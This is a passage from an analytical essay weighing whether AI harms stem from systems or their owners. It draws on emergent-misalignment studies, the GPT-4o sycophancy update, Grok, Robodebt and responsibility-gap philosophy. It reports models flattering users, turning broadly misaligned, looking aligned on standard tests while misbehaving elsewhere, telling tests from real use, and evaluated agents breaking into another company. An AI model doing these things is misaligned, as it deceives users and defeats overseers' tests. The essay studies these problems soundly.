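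The most quoted figure, about 20% misaligned answers, also makes the effect look more frequent than it was. It comes from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. They asked a model trained on wrong car advice how to make money quickly, and its first suggestion was robbing a bank. The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, in which developers score the model's own answers instead of showing it examples to copy. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they associated with a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misbehave,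 and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. One plausible explanation is that the model had already learned to imitate unpleasant characters from its original training text, and the narrow training made it do so more often.

Later studies disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tried 12 openly available models, each with two training runs. Only two showed the effect in both runs. Each of those had more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and across all the models the effect tended to increase with size. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested two GPT models and two openly available ones with more than 200 billion parameters, and alignment fell in all four. Large models may be more susceptible, which would explain the different results, but these studies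 tested too few of them to prove it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that even within an affected model, the misbehaviour varies from question to question.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models usually learned the coding task before they started to misbehave. In five of the seven runs that showed emergent misalignment, the researchers could have stopped training when the model had learned at least 90% of the task and showed no significant misalignment. In the other two, stopping in time would have left the model with only 75% or 87% of the task learned. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long.

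That is good news for developers and supports the people-first view, but stopping early works only if the tests detect the problem. Wang and colleagues reported that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment completely. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reported that after 10,000 such examples, a misaligned GPT-4o model did almost perfectly on the standard questions but still gave misaligned answers in a context resembling its earlier training. A developer who relied on the standard questions would have thought the problem was gone.

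These experiments are also artificial, because the researchers deliberately trained the models on bad answers. When Wang and colleagues used data written by people, they saw broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A company is unlikely to train a model on thousands of wrong answers on purpose, though it might do so by accident.

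Suppose a company has done that. Under the replacement test, replacing only the system with one of the smaller models would probably remove the broad misbehaviour. The effect of replacing only the people depends on the date. In 2024 even a conscientious team would have had no reason to ask its coding model questions about ruling the world. By 2026 such a team could test for the misbehaviour during training and would often avoid it. So the misbehaviour could be nobody's fault in 2024 but the result of negligence in 2026, even with the same technology.

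### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in its chatbot ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it gave users pleasing answers even when it shouldn't. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On Sunday 27 April the company responded by changing the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

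OpenAI had not set out to make the model flatter people. The company trains ChatGPT with reinforcement learning, scoring each answer on a combination of reward signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These were reasonable to include because a thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

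For example, suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and user feedback for 20%, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If the two count equally, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5, and training pushes the model towards flattery. The flattering answer wins whenever user feedback counts for more than a third of the total, and a developer could easily pass that point without noticing.

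People still had several chances to prevent the harm. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's published guidelines for its models discouraged it, but none of the tests before release measured it. The results of the other tests looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update despite these doubts, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It had already said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

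The *New York Times* gave a harsher account, summarised by The Decoder, in which the share of users who came back each day or week had become a key measure of success at ChatGPT. The newspaper reports that a version called "HH" did best in A/B tests because people returned to it more often, and that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone warned against releasing it because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing. Managers are more to blame if they ignored a specific warning, as the newspaper reports, than if they heard only a vague one, as OpenAI's account suggests.

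On either account, OpenAI had little control over individual answers and had set no effective limit on flattery, but it could stop the update and did so within five days of starting the release. The model also failed the tracking condition, because it responded to users' approval rather than their interests. The tracing condition is easier to meet here, because people at OpenAI knew roughly how the training worked and the company accepts that it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly.

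The replacement test can be applied to the managers or to the model. Managers who took the testers' doubts seriously would have held back the more sycophantic update. If the actual managers had used a different company's model, they would still have rewarded approval, counted return visits and not tested for sycophancy, so they could well have ended up with a similar product. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the problem affects the whole industry. The release therefore seems to have depended mostly on people. But the same experts saw no easy fix, and Fortune reported that fully addressing sycophancy would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models, so some sycophancy would probably have remained even under better managers.

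### The system-first argument

In both of these cases, people noticed the behaviour and had ways to reduce or reverse it. Defenders of the system-first view fear that this won't always be possible. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems are becoming more capable.
2. Developers cannot yet reliably specify what a system should aim for, or verify that it does so.
3. Therefore, AI systems could cause serious harm even if their developers mean well.

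The first premise has strong support. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour. A year earlier, the figure was under ten minutes. They wrote that progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue or speed up. The argument depends only on systems becoming somewhat more capable than they are now.

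The second premise contains one claim about specification and another about verification. The GPT-4o update supports the first, because OpenAI had written down that it did not want sycophancy and then trained a model in a way that encouraged it. The misaligned models that passed standard tests support the second, as does the finding, in the report chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that more models can tell a test from real use. Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that several concerns "were only theoretical until this year". Transformer lists early signs of deception and cheating among them. The premise is about reliability, though. Developers still get most of the behaviour they want most of the time, which is why people use these products.

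The argument also needs a third premise, that somebody will give such systems access to things that matter. A very capable and badly misaligned system won't do serious harm if it can only choose hold music. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to put more capable systems into high-stakes settings, such as defence and government, with wider permissions. Once a system has enough access, either misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could cause a disaster. Stix and colleagues think it highly likely that society will eventually face a threat of this kind, but they base this view on a theoretical model and don't estimate how likely any particular scenario is.

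With that premise added, the argument shows that serious harm is possible, but not how probable it is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from August 2026, reports growing evidence that AI systems have abilities that could undermine human control, and that they use them in certain scenarios. It also says that these abilities are still insufficient for a loss of control in the strict sense.

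The added premise is about people, which weakens the claim that developers' good intentions can't prevent the harm. A developer who accepts the second premise can refuse to give the system dangerous access. She may lose business to a less careful rival, but that is an incentive problem, which is what the people-first view is about.

### Is AI a normal technology?

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the system-first argument. They hold that the risk depends mainly on how people deploy AI, so a model's capabilities in a laboratory are only weak evidence of the harm it will do.

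An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute agrees with much of their earlier criticism of model-centred regulation, and similarly argues that harm comes from the way people, institutions and technology interact. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, the emphasis on the broken levee led to a flood control system that cost $14.5 billion. But failing infrastructure and weakened public services, which a better levee doesn't fix, also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths. In the same way, a company can test a model's outputs thoroughly and still miss harms that develop when people rely on a chatbot in ways the company didn't anticipate. The essay compares this with the car industry, where manufacturers must plan for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles even if the contract forbids it.

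This objection fits the insurer's case well and the GPT-4o update fairly well, since the update would have harmed no users if the company hadn't released it. The objection is also practical, because a hospital can immediately restrict what a model does but can't wait for researchers to work out how to specify and verify a model's aims.

The usual reply is that some risks arise before deployment. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that an advanced system could escape its developer's control or be stolen, and that a general-purpose model can be dangerous because of its capabilities, whatever its makers intend. By 2026 this concern was more than hypothetical. That July, OpenAI agents that were being evaluated, and were not on sale, broke into the AI company Hugging Face, an incident that a later section examines.

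A defender of Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that an evaluation is also a kind of deployment, since people decide which tools and networks the agents can reach. That is a fair point, and it fits Stix and colleagues' advice about permissions. But if "deployment" includes every time someone runs a model, nearly everyone can agree that risk depends on deployment, and the objection no longer helps us decide whether to worry more about the model or about how people use it.

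Unreliable tests are a problem for both sides, because people need to know something about how a system behaves before they can set sensible limits. Deployment doesn't always leave much time to learn this. OpenAI completed its update in two days on a service with hundreds of millions of users. It discovered the mistake quickly, perhaps because flattery is easy to notice. A fault that appears only in unusual contexts could go unnoticed for much longer.

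The two camps do talk to each other. Kapoor was in the writing group for Bengio and colleagues' report and Narayanan was a senior adviser, though neither necessarily agrees with all of it. The two arguments differ mainly over whether the limits people set will keep working as systems become more capable. If they do, it makes sense to concentrate on deployment. If they don't, careful deployers will need a solution to the problem in the second premise, which they don't have yet. Even then, a loss of control could also begin with somebody's deliberate decision to release a highly autonomous system, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes.

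## When the system does what its owners want

An AI system can also do a great deal of harm while its owners fully control it. Suppose the insurer replaces its unreliable model with one that follows instructions perfectly, and the owners tell it to refuse 30% of surgery requests, starting with the patients who seem least likely to appeal. The model would do so in tests and in real use alike, and a breakthrough in making AI systems obedient would not help the patients.

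### The people-first argument

The people-first argument generalises from cases like this one:

1. AI systems serve aims that somebody chose.
2. Much of the documented harm comes from systems that work as intended, or from careless deployment.
3. Better control over AI systems gives more power to the people in charge of them.
4. Therefore, the aims and incentives of those people deserve scrutiny first.

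In a 2020 essay for *Nature*, the AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri argued that words such as "fair" and "good" are vague enough to fit almost any AI system, and that researchers should instead ask how a system shifts power. The insurer's model, for example, might refuse men and women at equal rates, and the company could truthfully call it fair in that respect. But the model would still make it easier for the owners to refuse surgery and harder for patients to get it.

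*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, compares companies to badly designed AI. Chiang starts from Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking machine that destroys civilisation to make room for more strawberry fields. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) quotes him explaining that technologists take this scenario seriously because they are used to companies that pursue growth in much the same way. The people who run a company can ask whether growth is a good idea, but the market doesn't reward them for asking. In the excerpts reprinted in *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022), he is far more concerned about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about a superintelligent machine.

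In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the dangers of large language models, replied through the research institute DAIR (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected that it focused on hypothetical "powerful digital minds" while companies were already exploiting workers, taking other people's data and gathering power. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and be accountable for what their products produce.

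Later writers say more about particular companies. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot can't be responsible for anything, so the company that provides it should be. One of his examples is an internal Meta policy document, reported by Reuters, that permitted its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, so a chatbot that did this would have been following the company's rules. Meta apparently withdrew the wording afterwards. Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, complains that the more people discuss what AI might decide to do on its own, the less they discuss what its makers are choosing to do with it now.

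The claim that systems serve chosen aims is true of the insurer's model, which did what the insurer wanted, but it needs qualifying for language models. OpenAI chose to reward users' approval and got flattery, which it had not intended. The claim about documented harm is plausible if worded with "much" rather than "most", because nobody has a neutral count. Such a count would also leave out harms that haven't happened yet, which are the main concern of the system-first view.

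The claim about power seems right to me in one important respect. Employees can refuse an order, work slowly or talk to a journalist, and an obedient machine does none of these things.

The effect depends on who holds the control, since a court or regulator could also use an obedient system. Even if all three premises are true, they don't show that owners deserve scrutiny *first*. That requires a comparison with the harm well-meaning owners would do by accident.

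### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover supposed welfare overpayments. It used the rule from Vredenburgh's example, which spread a person's income evenly over the fortnights of the year, though the law based each fortnight's benefit on what the person earned in that fortnight.

This example of what goes wrong uses invented figures. Suppose the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$300. A student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing. For the other 13 fortnights she studies, earns nothing and receives the full A$600 a fortnight. She has done everything correctly and owes nothing.

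The program has only her income for the year, A$26,000, which it divides by 26 to get A$1,000 a fortnight. That is A$700 above the threshold, so it calculates that her benefit should have been A$350 lower in each of the 13 fortnights when she claimed, and that she owes A$4,550. The scheme could add a 10% penalty, which would bring the demand to A$5,005.

The same calculation would be correct for someone who earned a steady A$1,000 every fortnight, but many people on benefits don't have steady earnings. An expert report for the later inquiry, described on Austaxpolicy, called the practice completely flawed and noted that it works particularly badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

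That inquiry was a royal commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, and it reported in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview, which explains that officials had compared tax records with benefit records before Robodebt and used a mismatch as a reason to look at someone's file. They examined about 20,000 files a year, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the mismatch themselves, sometimes five years later, although the department's website had told them to keep their payslips for only six months. If someone didn't reply, the program averaged their income and raised a debt. By late 2016 the department was sending out 20,000 notices a week.

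The department's staff deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. The expected savings depended on keeping people away from staff. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation either, so the rule was opaque to the people who received them, even though it was simple. In Burrell's terms this was concealment, and the department could have ended it by explaining the rule in a paragraph of plain English.

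Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In early 2015 officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards said no new legislation was needed, and falsely claimed that income would be assessed the same way as before. By January 2017 newspapers were full of reports of false debts, and the inquiry thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then. Ministers defended it instead. In 2018 outside lawyers sent the department a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but the department neither had the opinion finalised nor acted on it. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after two people had challenged their debts in court.

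Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". According to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*, the inquiry found that the scheme had caused at least three known suicides. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. In June 2021, the Federal Court approved a first class-action settlement that added A$112 million, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

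The claimants appealed after the inquiry uncovered new evidence. On 23 June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that the scheme affected about 450,000 people and that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the money, an average of A$3,800 each.

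The consequences for individual officials were much smaller. In March 2026 Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC, 2026) published its findings on six people whom the inquiry had referred to it. It found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled another department while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government. NACC referred neither to prosecutors, because key admissions from its investigation could not be used in a criminal trial. It made no finding of corruption against the other four, including former prime minister Scott Morrison (Monash Lens, *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*).

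The scheme's history is close to a real experiment for the replacement test. Data-matching worked without mass false debts while officials treated a mismatch as a reason to check, but it produced hundreds of thousands of them when their successors treated a mismatch as proof. Replacing only the people would therefore have prevented most of the harm. Replacing only the program could have prevented it too, if the new program had used people's actual fortnightly earnings. But somebody would have had to collect those earnings from employers, and the scheme existed to avoid that expense.

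The software did make some unexpected errors. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, or counted the same job twice because an employer's name didn't match. The department had launched the online system nationally without properly evaluating its pilot, so these faults look more like the result of careless deployment than a loss of control.

As a defender of the system-first view might point out, Robodebt wasn't AI in the modern sense, because nobody trained it on data. We can conclude from it that a legible and predictable system can do enormous harm, but not how much harm an illegible one would do in better hands.

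### Grok

Grok is a better test of that question because it is a large language model whose outputs have sometimes surprised its owners. Musk's company xAI makes it, and users of his social network X can ask it questions in public posts. xAI trains the model and also gives it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that accompanies every conversation. An employee with access can change the prompt in minutes.

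In February 2025 users discovered that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without asking, and the company reversed it. In May Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had modified the prompt without authorisation to make Grok give a specific answer on a political topic. It promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

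A worse episode followed in July. After xAI added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In its apology, xAI blamed an update to the code around the model, not the model itself. It said Grok had run for 16 hours on outdated instructions to be blunt, not to worry about offending people, and to match the tone of the post it was answering. Grok matched the tone of extremist posts too.

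Somebody at xAI wrote these instructions, whether or not managers approved every change. The company evidently wanted a chatbot that would offend some people. It presumably did not want one that praised Hitler, and that behaviour was hard to control. In February and May, the company blamed individual employees, but by July it had had two warnings of how easily a few lines of text could change what Grok told the public.

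The image scandal was much less surprising. In August 2025 xAI released an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting for sexual content. In late December X made it easy to edit other people's pictures with Grok, and users asked it to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images, so the totals are rough.

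On 9 January 2026 X restricted the feature to paying subscribers but did not remove it. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, California's attorney general announced one on 14 January, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. In mid-January X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

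Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had generated. Even if that was true, his company chose to allow sexual content and to offer the editing tool to a huge public without effective limits. People had been using "nudify" apps on photographs of women and girls for years, so a careful team would have expected Grok to get the same requests. No one at xAI needed to predict any particular image, just as the insurer's manager didn't need to predict which patient her model would wrongly refuse.

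Under the replacement test, different owners would probably have prevented all of these episodes, since they wouldn't have written those instructions or released the image tool in that form. Replacing only the model gives mixed results. Another company's model would probably have followed the instruction about South Africa too. With the July instructions, it might have been rude without praising Hitler. A model that refused to undress people would have stopped the image scandal, but training and filters let developers decide much of what a model refuses. Owners who wanted a permissive product could have loosened those limits or picked a different model. It would therefore be hard to keep a different model in Grok for long unless its owners' aims also changed.

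### Do warnings about AI serve the companies that issue them?

Some people-first critics go further and claim that talk of uncontrollable AI benefits AI companies. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). Executives rarely say this about their own industry, and critics have suggested several ways they might benefit.

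Predictions of AI catastrophe and calls for a slowdown can bring AI companies money and an advantage over competitors. Houser argues that predictions of apocalypse attract investors by making a product sound powerful, and that a slowdown might give some companies more time to increase their revenue before selling shares to the public. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* pointed out that the 2023 pause letter mainly targeted OpenAI and would have given OpenAI's rivals time to catch up. Musk signed the letter and announced xAI a few months later. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that his foundation was a major donor to the institute behind the letter, and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", said that the letter's narrative benefited the institute's supporters.

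Companies may also escape some blame. Houser borrows the term "accountability sink" from the writer Dan Davies for something that lets people pass responsibility along until no one holds it. If people think of an AI system as a mysterious creature that its makers discovered, they may forget to ask why the makers built and released it.

This is decent evidence that companies can benefit from such warnings, but weaker evidence that they issue them for that reason. The suggested motives also aren't all consistent. The pause would have hurt OpenAI and helped its rivals, so the industry didn't have a single interest in it. Warnings can also bring regulation that companies dislike. Chiang thought the fears were probably genuine, and Houser accepts that there are many true believers.

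Whether a warning is true doesn't depend on the motives of the people giving it, either. Replying to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, Alexander (2018) observed that Hollywood celebrities campaign about global warming and that Hollywood has serious problems of its own, which tells us nothing about carbon dioxide. He added that the concern about AI started with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, not with technology executives, and that Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the executives did. Alexander is right about the logic, but he is a little unfair to Chiang, who was mainly criticizing how companies behave.

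A self-interested warning should count for less than a disinterested one. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous. Its maker would warn us with a probability of 90% if it were dangerous and 80% if it were not, because warnings are good publicity. The maker's warning should raise our estimate only to about 11%. If an outside expert would give the same warning with a probability of 60% if the system were dangerous and 10% if it were not, the expert's warning should raise our estimate from 10% to 40%. Neither warning should lower our estimate, so the company's motives are a reason to look for better evidence rather than to feel safe.

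Finding an independent expert may be difficult. The "Stochastic Parrots" reply says that academics in the field largely depend on Silicon Valley for money. Test results and incident reports that outsiders can check are more useful than anyone's signature.

A company's warnings, if sincere, also make its position worse when something goes wrong. An executive who has publicly compared her product with nuclear war can't easily claim afterwards that nobody could have foreseen serious harm. *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine* (Galbraith, 2026) makes roughly this point in its headline. A company that raises money by warning of danger therefore gives its critics evidence of what it knew.

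### Can good owners lose control?

The main objection to the people-first argument is that good owners can still lose control of their systems. Robodebt and Grok don't test this well, because in both cases the people in charge ignored warnings or made choices that many others would have rejected. Emergent misalignment is better evidence, because a conscientious team in 2024 could have caused it by accident without knowing to test for it. No one would have chosen the resulting behaviour, so the first premise of the people-first argument fails in that case.

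Defenders of the argument can reply that somebody still chose to build the system and give it access to things that matter. "Stochastic Parrots" describes the race towards larger models as a set of decisions driven by profit, not a path that companies have to follow. This reply is strong when a company knows that its methods are unreliable and proceeds anyway. It is less convincing when people have taken reasonable precautions and the system fails because of an unknown fault. A hospital that uses a well-tested model because it finds more cancers has also made a choice, but examining the hospital's incentives won't reveal a fault in the model.

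The two worries are also connected because an owner can use an AI system to dominate other people only if it reliably does what he wants. Solving the control problem would therefore make accidents less of a worry but bad owners more dangerous. Research on control needs to come with some limit on what owners may do with the result, such as the proposal in Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) that agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them.

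Publishing Robodebt's rules would have quickly exposed what was wrong with it. Publishing a frontier model's instructions would reveal much less, because the model may behave badly even if its instructions are sensible. An owner who can't find the fault can still restrict the model, but her good intentions protect the public only while she can afford to act on them, unless a rule also binds her competitors.

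## The responsibility gap: the argument and its premises

A hospital can choose a well-tested model, take reasonable precautions and still harm a patient through a fault nobody knew about. Philosophers have disagreed for two decades about whether anyone is responsible in such cases. Some think learning machines create a responsibility gap, where an AI system causes harm and it would be unfair to hold anybody responsible for it.

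### The argument of Matthias and Sparrow

If an ordinary machine works as its manual describes, the person operating it is responsible for what it does. If its brakes fail without warning, she isn't, because she didn't have enough control over it. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that the makers and operators of machines that learn can't, even in principle, predict what the machines will do, so it would be unjust to hold these people responsible. He thought society had to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

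In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something we would call a war crime if a soldier did it. He considered the designers, the commanding officer and the machine, and rejected all of them. The designers built the weapon to make its own decisions, and the more it learns, the more those decisions reflect its experience instead of their programming. The officer gives general orders but doesn't pick the targets. The machine can't suffer, so punishing it makes no sense. Sparrow also believed a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the crimes committed in it. He therefore concluded that armies shouldn't use these weapons, whereas Matthias expected society to go on using learning machines.

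Their shared argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody has that control or foresight over what a learning system does.
3. The system itself can't be responsible.
4. Therefore, when a learning system causes harm, nobody is responsible.

### Four gaps

"Responsible" in this argument means culpable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think this is too narrow and describe a separate gap for each of the four kinds of responsibility they distinguish.

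A culpability gap opens when AI gives people new and legitimate excuses. One example is an avoidable crash involving an automated car. One company built the car, another supplied the digital systems, a third developed the machine learning, and some of the data came from other drivers. Agencies set the standards and licensed the person behind the wheel. Each may have contributed to the crash, although none could have predicted or prevented it.

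A moral accountability gap opens when people can no longer explain to each other why they acted as they did, as when a doctor can't explain a machine's diagnosis to her patient. It can also open inside a company if engineers have no occasion to discuss what their product is for. A public accountability gap opens when citizens can't get an explanation from a public agency. For example, a government that relies on a private company's AI system gives some of its discretion to programmers and data analysts whose work the public can't easily examine. An active responsibility gap exists when people who have a duty to prevent harm don't recognise this duty, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. Managers who think only about a system's technical benefits are an example.

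Matthias and Sparrow's argument threatens culpability much more than the other three. An agency can explain why it bought a system even if it couldn't have predicted the system's mistakes. And a public accountability gap doesn't require a learning system. Robodebt's victims received debt notices that didn't explain a calculation simple enough to do on paper. (Some critics say that the culpability gap is also nothing new, and is only the familiar problem of many hands.)

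Still, a culpability gap could do damage. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that people who can expect a valid excuse have less reason to be careful. Victims may be less likely to receive compensation, and may feel helpless if there is no one they can legitimately be angry with.

### Responsibility without control

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) tests the claim that responsibility requires control with the example of a driver who has epilepsy. She knows that she might have a seizure at the wheel, drives anyway, has one, and injures a cyclist. She has no control over the car when it hits him, but she is a candidate for blame because she knew about the risk, weighed it against her wish to drive, and chose to take it. Similarly, an army officer who arms a child soldier can be responsible when the child kills civilians, although the officer didn't control the shots.

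Both cases resemble the drunk driver from the theory of meaningful human control, whose responsibility we trace back to the decision to drink. They show that a person can be culpable without having control at the moment of the harm. But the driver had control earlier and could have taken the bus, so the cases don't show that someone who never had control can be culpable.

We also hold people responsible for things somebody else did. If a boy breaks a neighbour's window, his mother should apologise and probably pay for it, even if she was at work and had brought him up well. The philosopher Trystan Goetze uses the idea of "moral entanglement" to extend this vicarious responsibility to autonomous systems, as Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) report in *The Accountability Horizon*.

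A person can also accept responsibility in advance. A general might announce that she will answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Victims would then know whom to hold responsible, and she might be more careful about deploying it. However, her announcement wouldn't make her culpable for a malfunction no one could have foreseen. It would also mean little if she couldn't withdraw the weapon, and a company could abuse the arrangement by paying a junior employee to sign. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues instead that the existing military chain of command can settle who is responsible for such weapons.

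So control matters less than Matthias and Sparrow supposed. Blame requires control over something, but that can be the decision to take a risk. Apologies, explanations and repairs may not require even that control.

### Foreseeing an error and foreseeing an error rate

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich uses this point against the claim that nobody has control over a learning system. As Oimann and Tollon summarise his argument in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon may have no control over whether it causes a particular harm, but she controls the risk of that harm because she decides whether to use the weapon at all.

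Something similar is true of foresight. Suppose a hospital has a breast cancer scanner that finds 97 of every 100 cancers. Nobody, including the people who built it, knows which cancers it will miss. For any one woman with cancer, the chance of a miss is only 3%. But if the hospital scans 100 women with cancer, and the misses are independent, the chance that the scanner finds every cancer is 0.97^100, or a little under 5%. The hospital can therefore be about 95% sure that the scanner will miss at least one. Among 1,000 women with cancer, the hospital should expect about 30 misses.

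A manager who says "we couldn't have known" is right that she couldn't tell which patients the scanner would miss, but she could have known that it would miss some. She can prepare for the misses by telling women that a clear result isn't a guarantee and asking anyone with symptoms to come back. If she instead sends a letter saying "you do not have cancer", and some women ignore a lump because of it, she is culpable even though she couldn't have named them in advance.

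If the hospital takes every sensible precaution, there may be nobody to blame when the scanner misses a woman's cancer. But suppose the hospital's radiologists used to find only 90 of every 100 cancers, and the scanner finds 97. Although a radiologist might have caught some of the three it misses, the hospital foresaw those misses and had a good reason to accept them.

It seems odd to call this a gap. *Responsibility Gaps* defines one as a mismatch between the responsibility we can attribute to people and the amount that, according to robust intuitions, somebody should bear. If nobody did anything wrong, no blame is missing, though the hospital may still owe the woman an explanation and some help. Among other sceptics, Köhler and colleagues think our ordinary ways of holding people responsible can cope with AI, and the philosopher Peter Königs doubts that responsibility gaps are a serious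 problem. Tibebu and Shemtaga summarise the sceptics' position as a belief that existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty.

But the hospital's defence depends on how reliable its figure of 97% is. If ten of the 100 women have dense breast tissue, and all three misses are among them, the scanner misses 30% of cancers in that group and none in anyone else. A manager who knows only the average can't warn the women who most need a warning. The figure may also stop being accurate when the hospital buys a new X-ray machine or starts to see older patients.

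An error rate also covers only the errors somebody thought to count. In 2024, a team that measured how often its coding model's code failed would have learned nothing about emergent misalignment. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that users can foresee the kinds of accident that self-driving cars and autonomous weapons cause, and should know about them if they don't. But it accepts that there may be a responsibility gap when the consequences are unforeseeable.

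Much therefore depends on how specific the foresight has to be, and philosophers disagree about this. A sensible standard would probably require people to foresee the kind of harm and have some idea of how likely it is. The hospital easily meets that standard, but the coding team doesn't.

### Could the machine be responsible?

Most authors agree with Matthias and Sparrow that the machine can't be responsible. According to *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a responsible person is a suitable target for reactions such as anger, praise and punishment, and these make sense only if they can affect her. Being able to be affected is necessary for responsibility but not sufficient, since a dog can feel pain, but we don't hold it responsible for knocking over a vase with its tail. The chapter argues that current AI systems don't meet even this condition.

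As Oimann and Tollon describe Sparrow's view, a machine would need, besides the capacity to suffer, inner states about as complex as ours, and it would have to express them in a way that makes the same moral demands on us as other people do. Heather Roff, who also writes about autonomous weapons, says a weapon can act without anyone's direct influence. She distinguishes this from the moral autonomy that responsibility requires.

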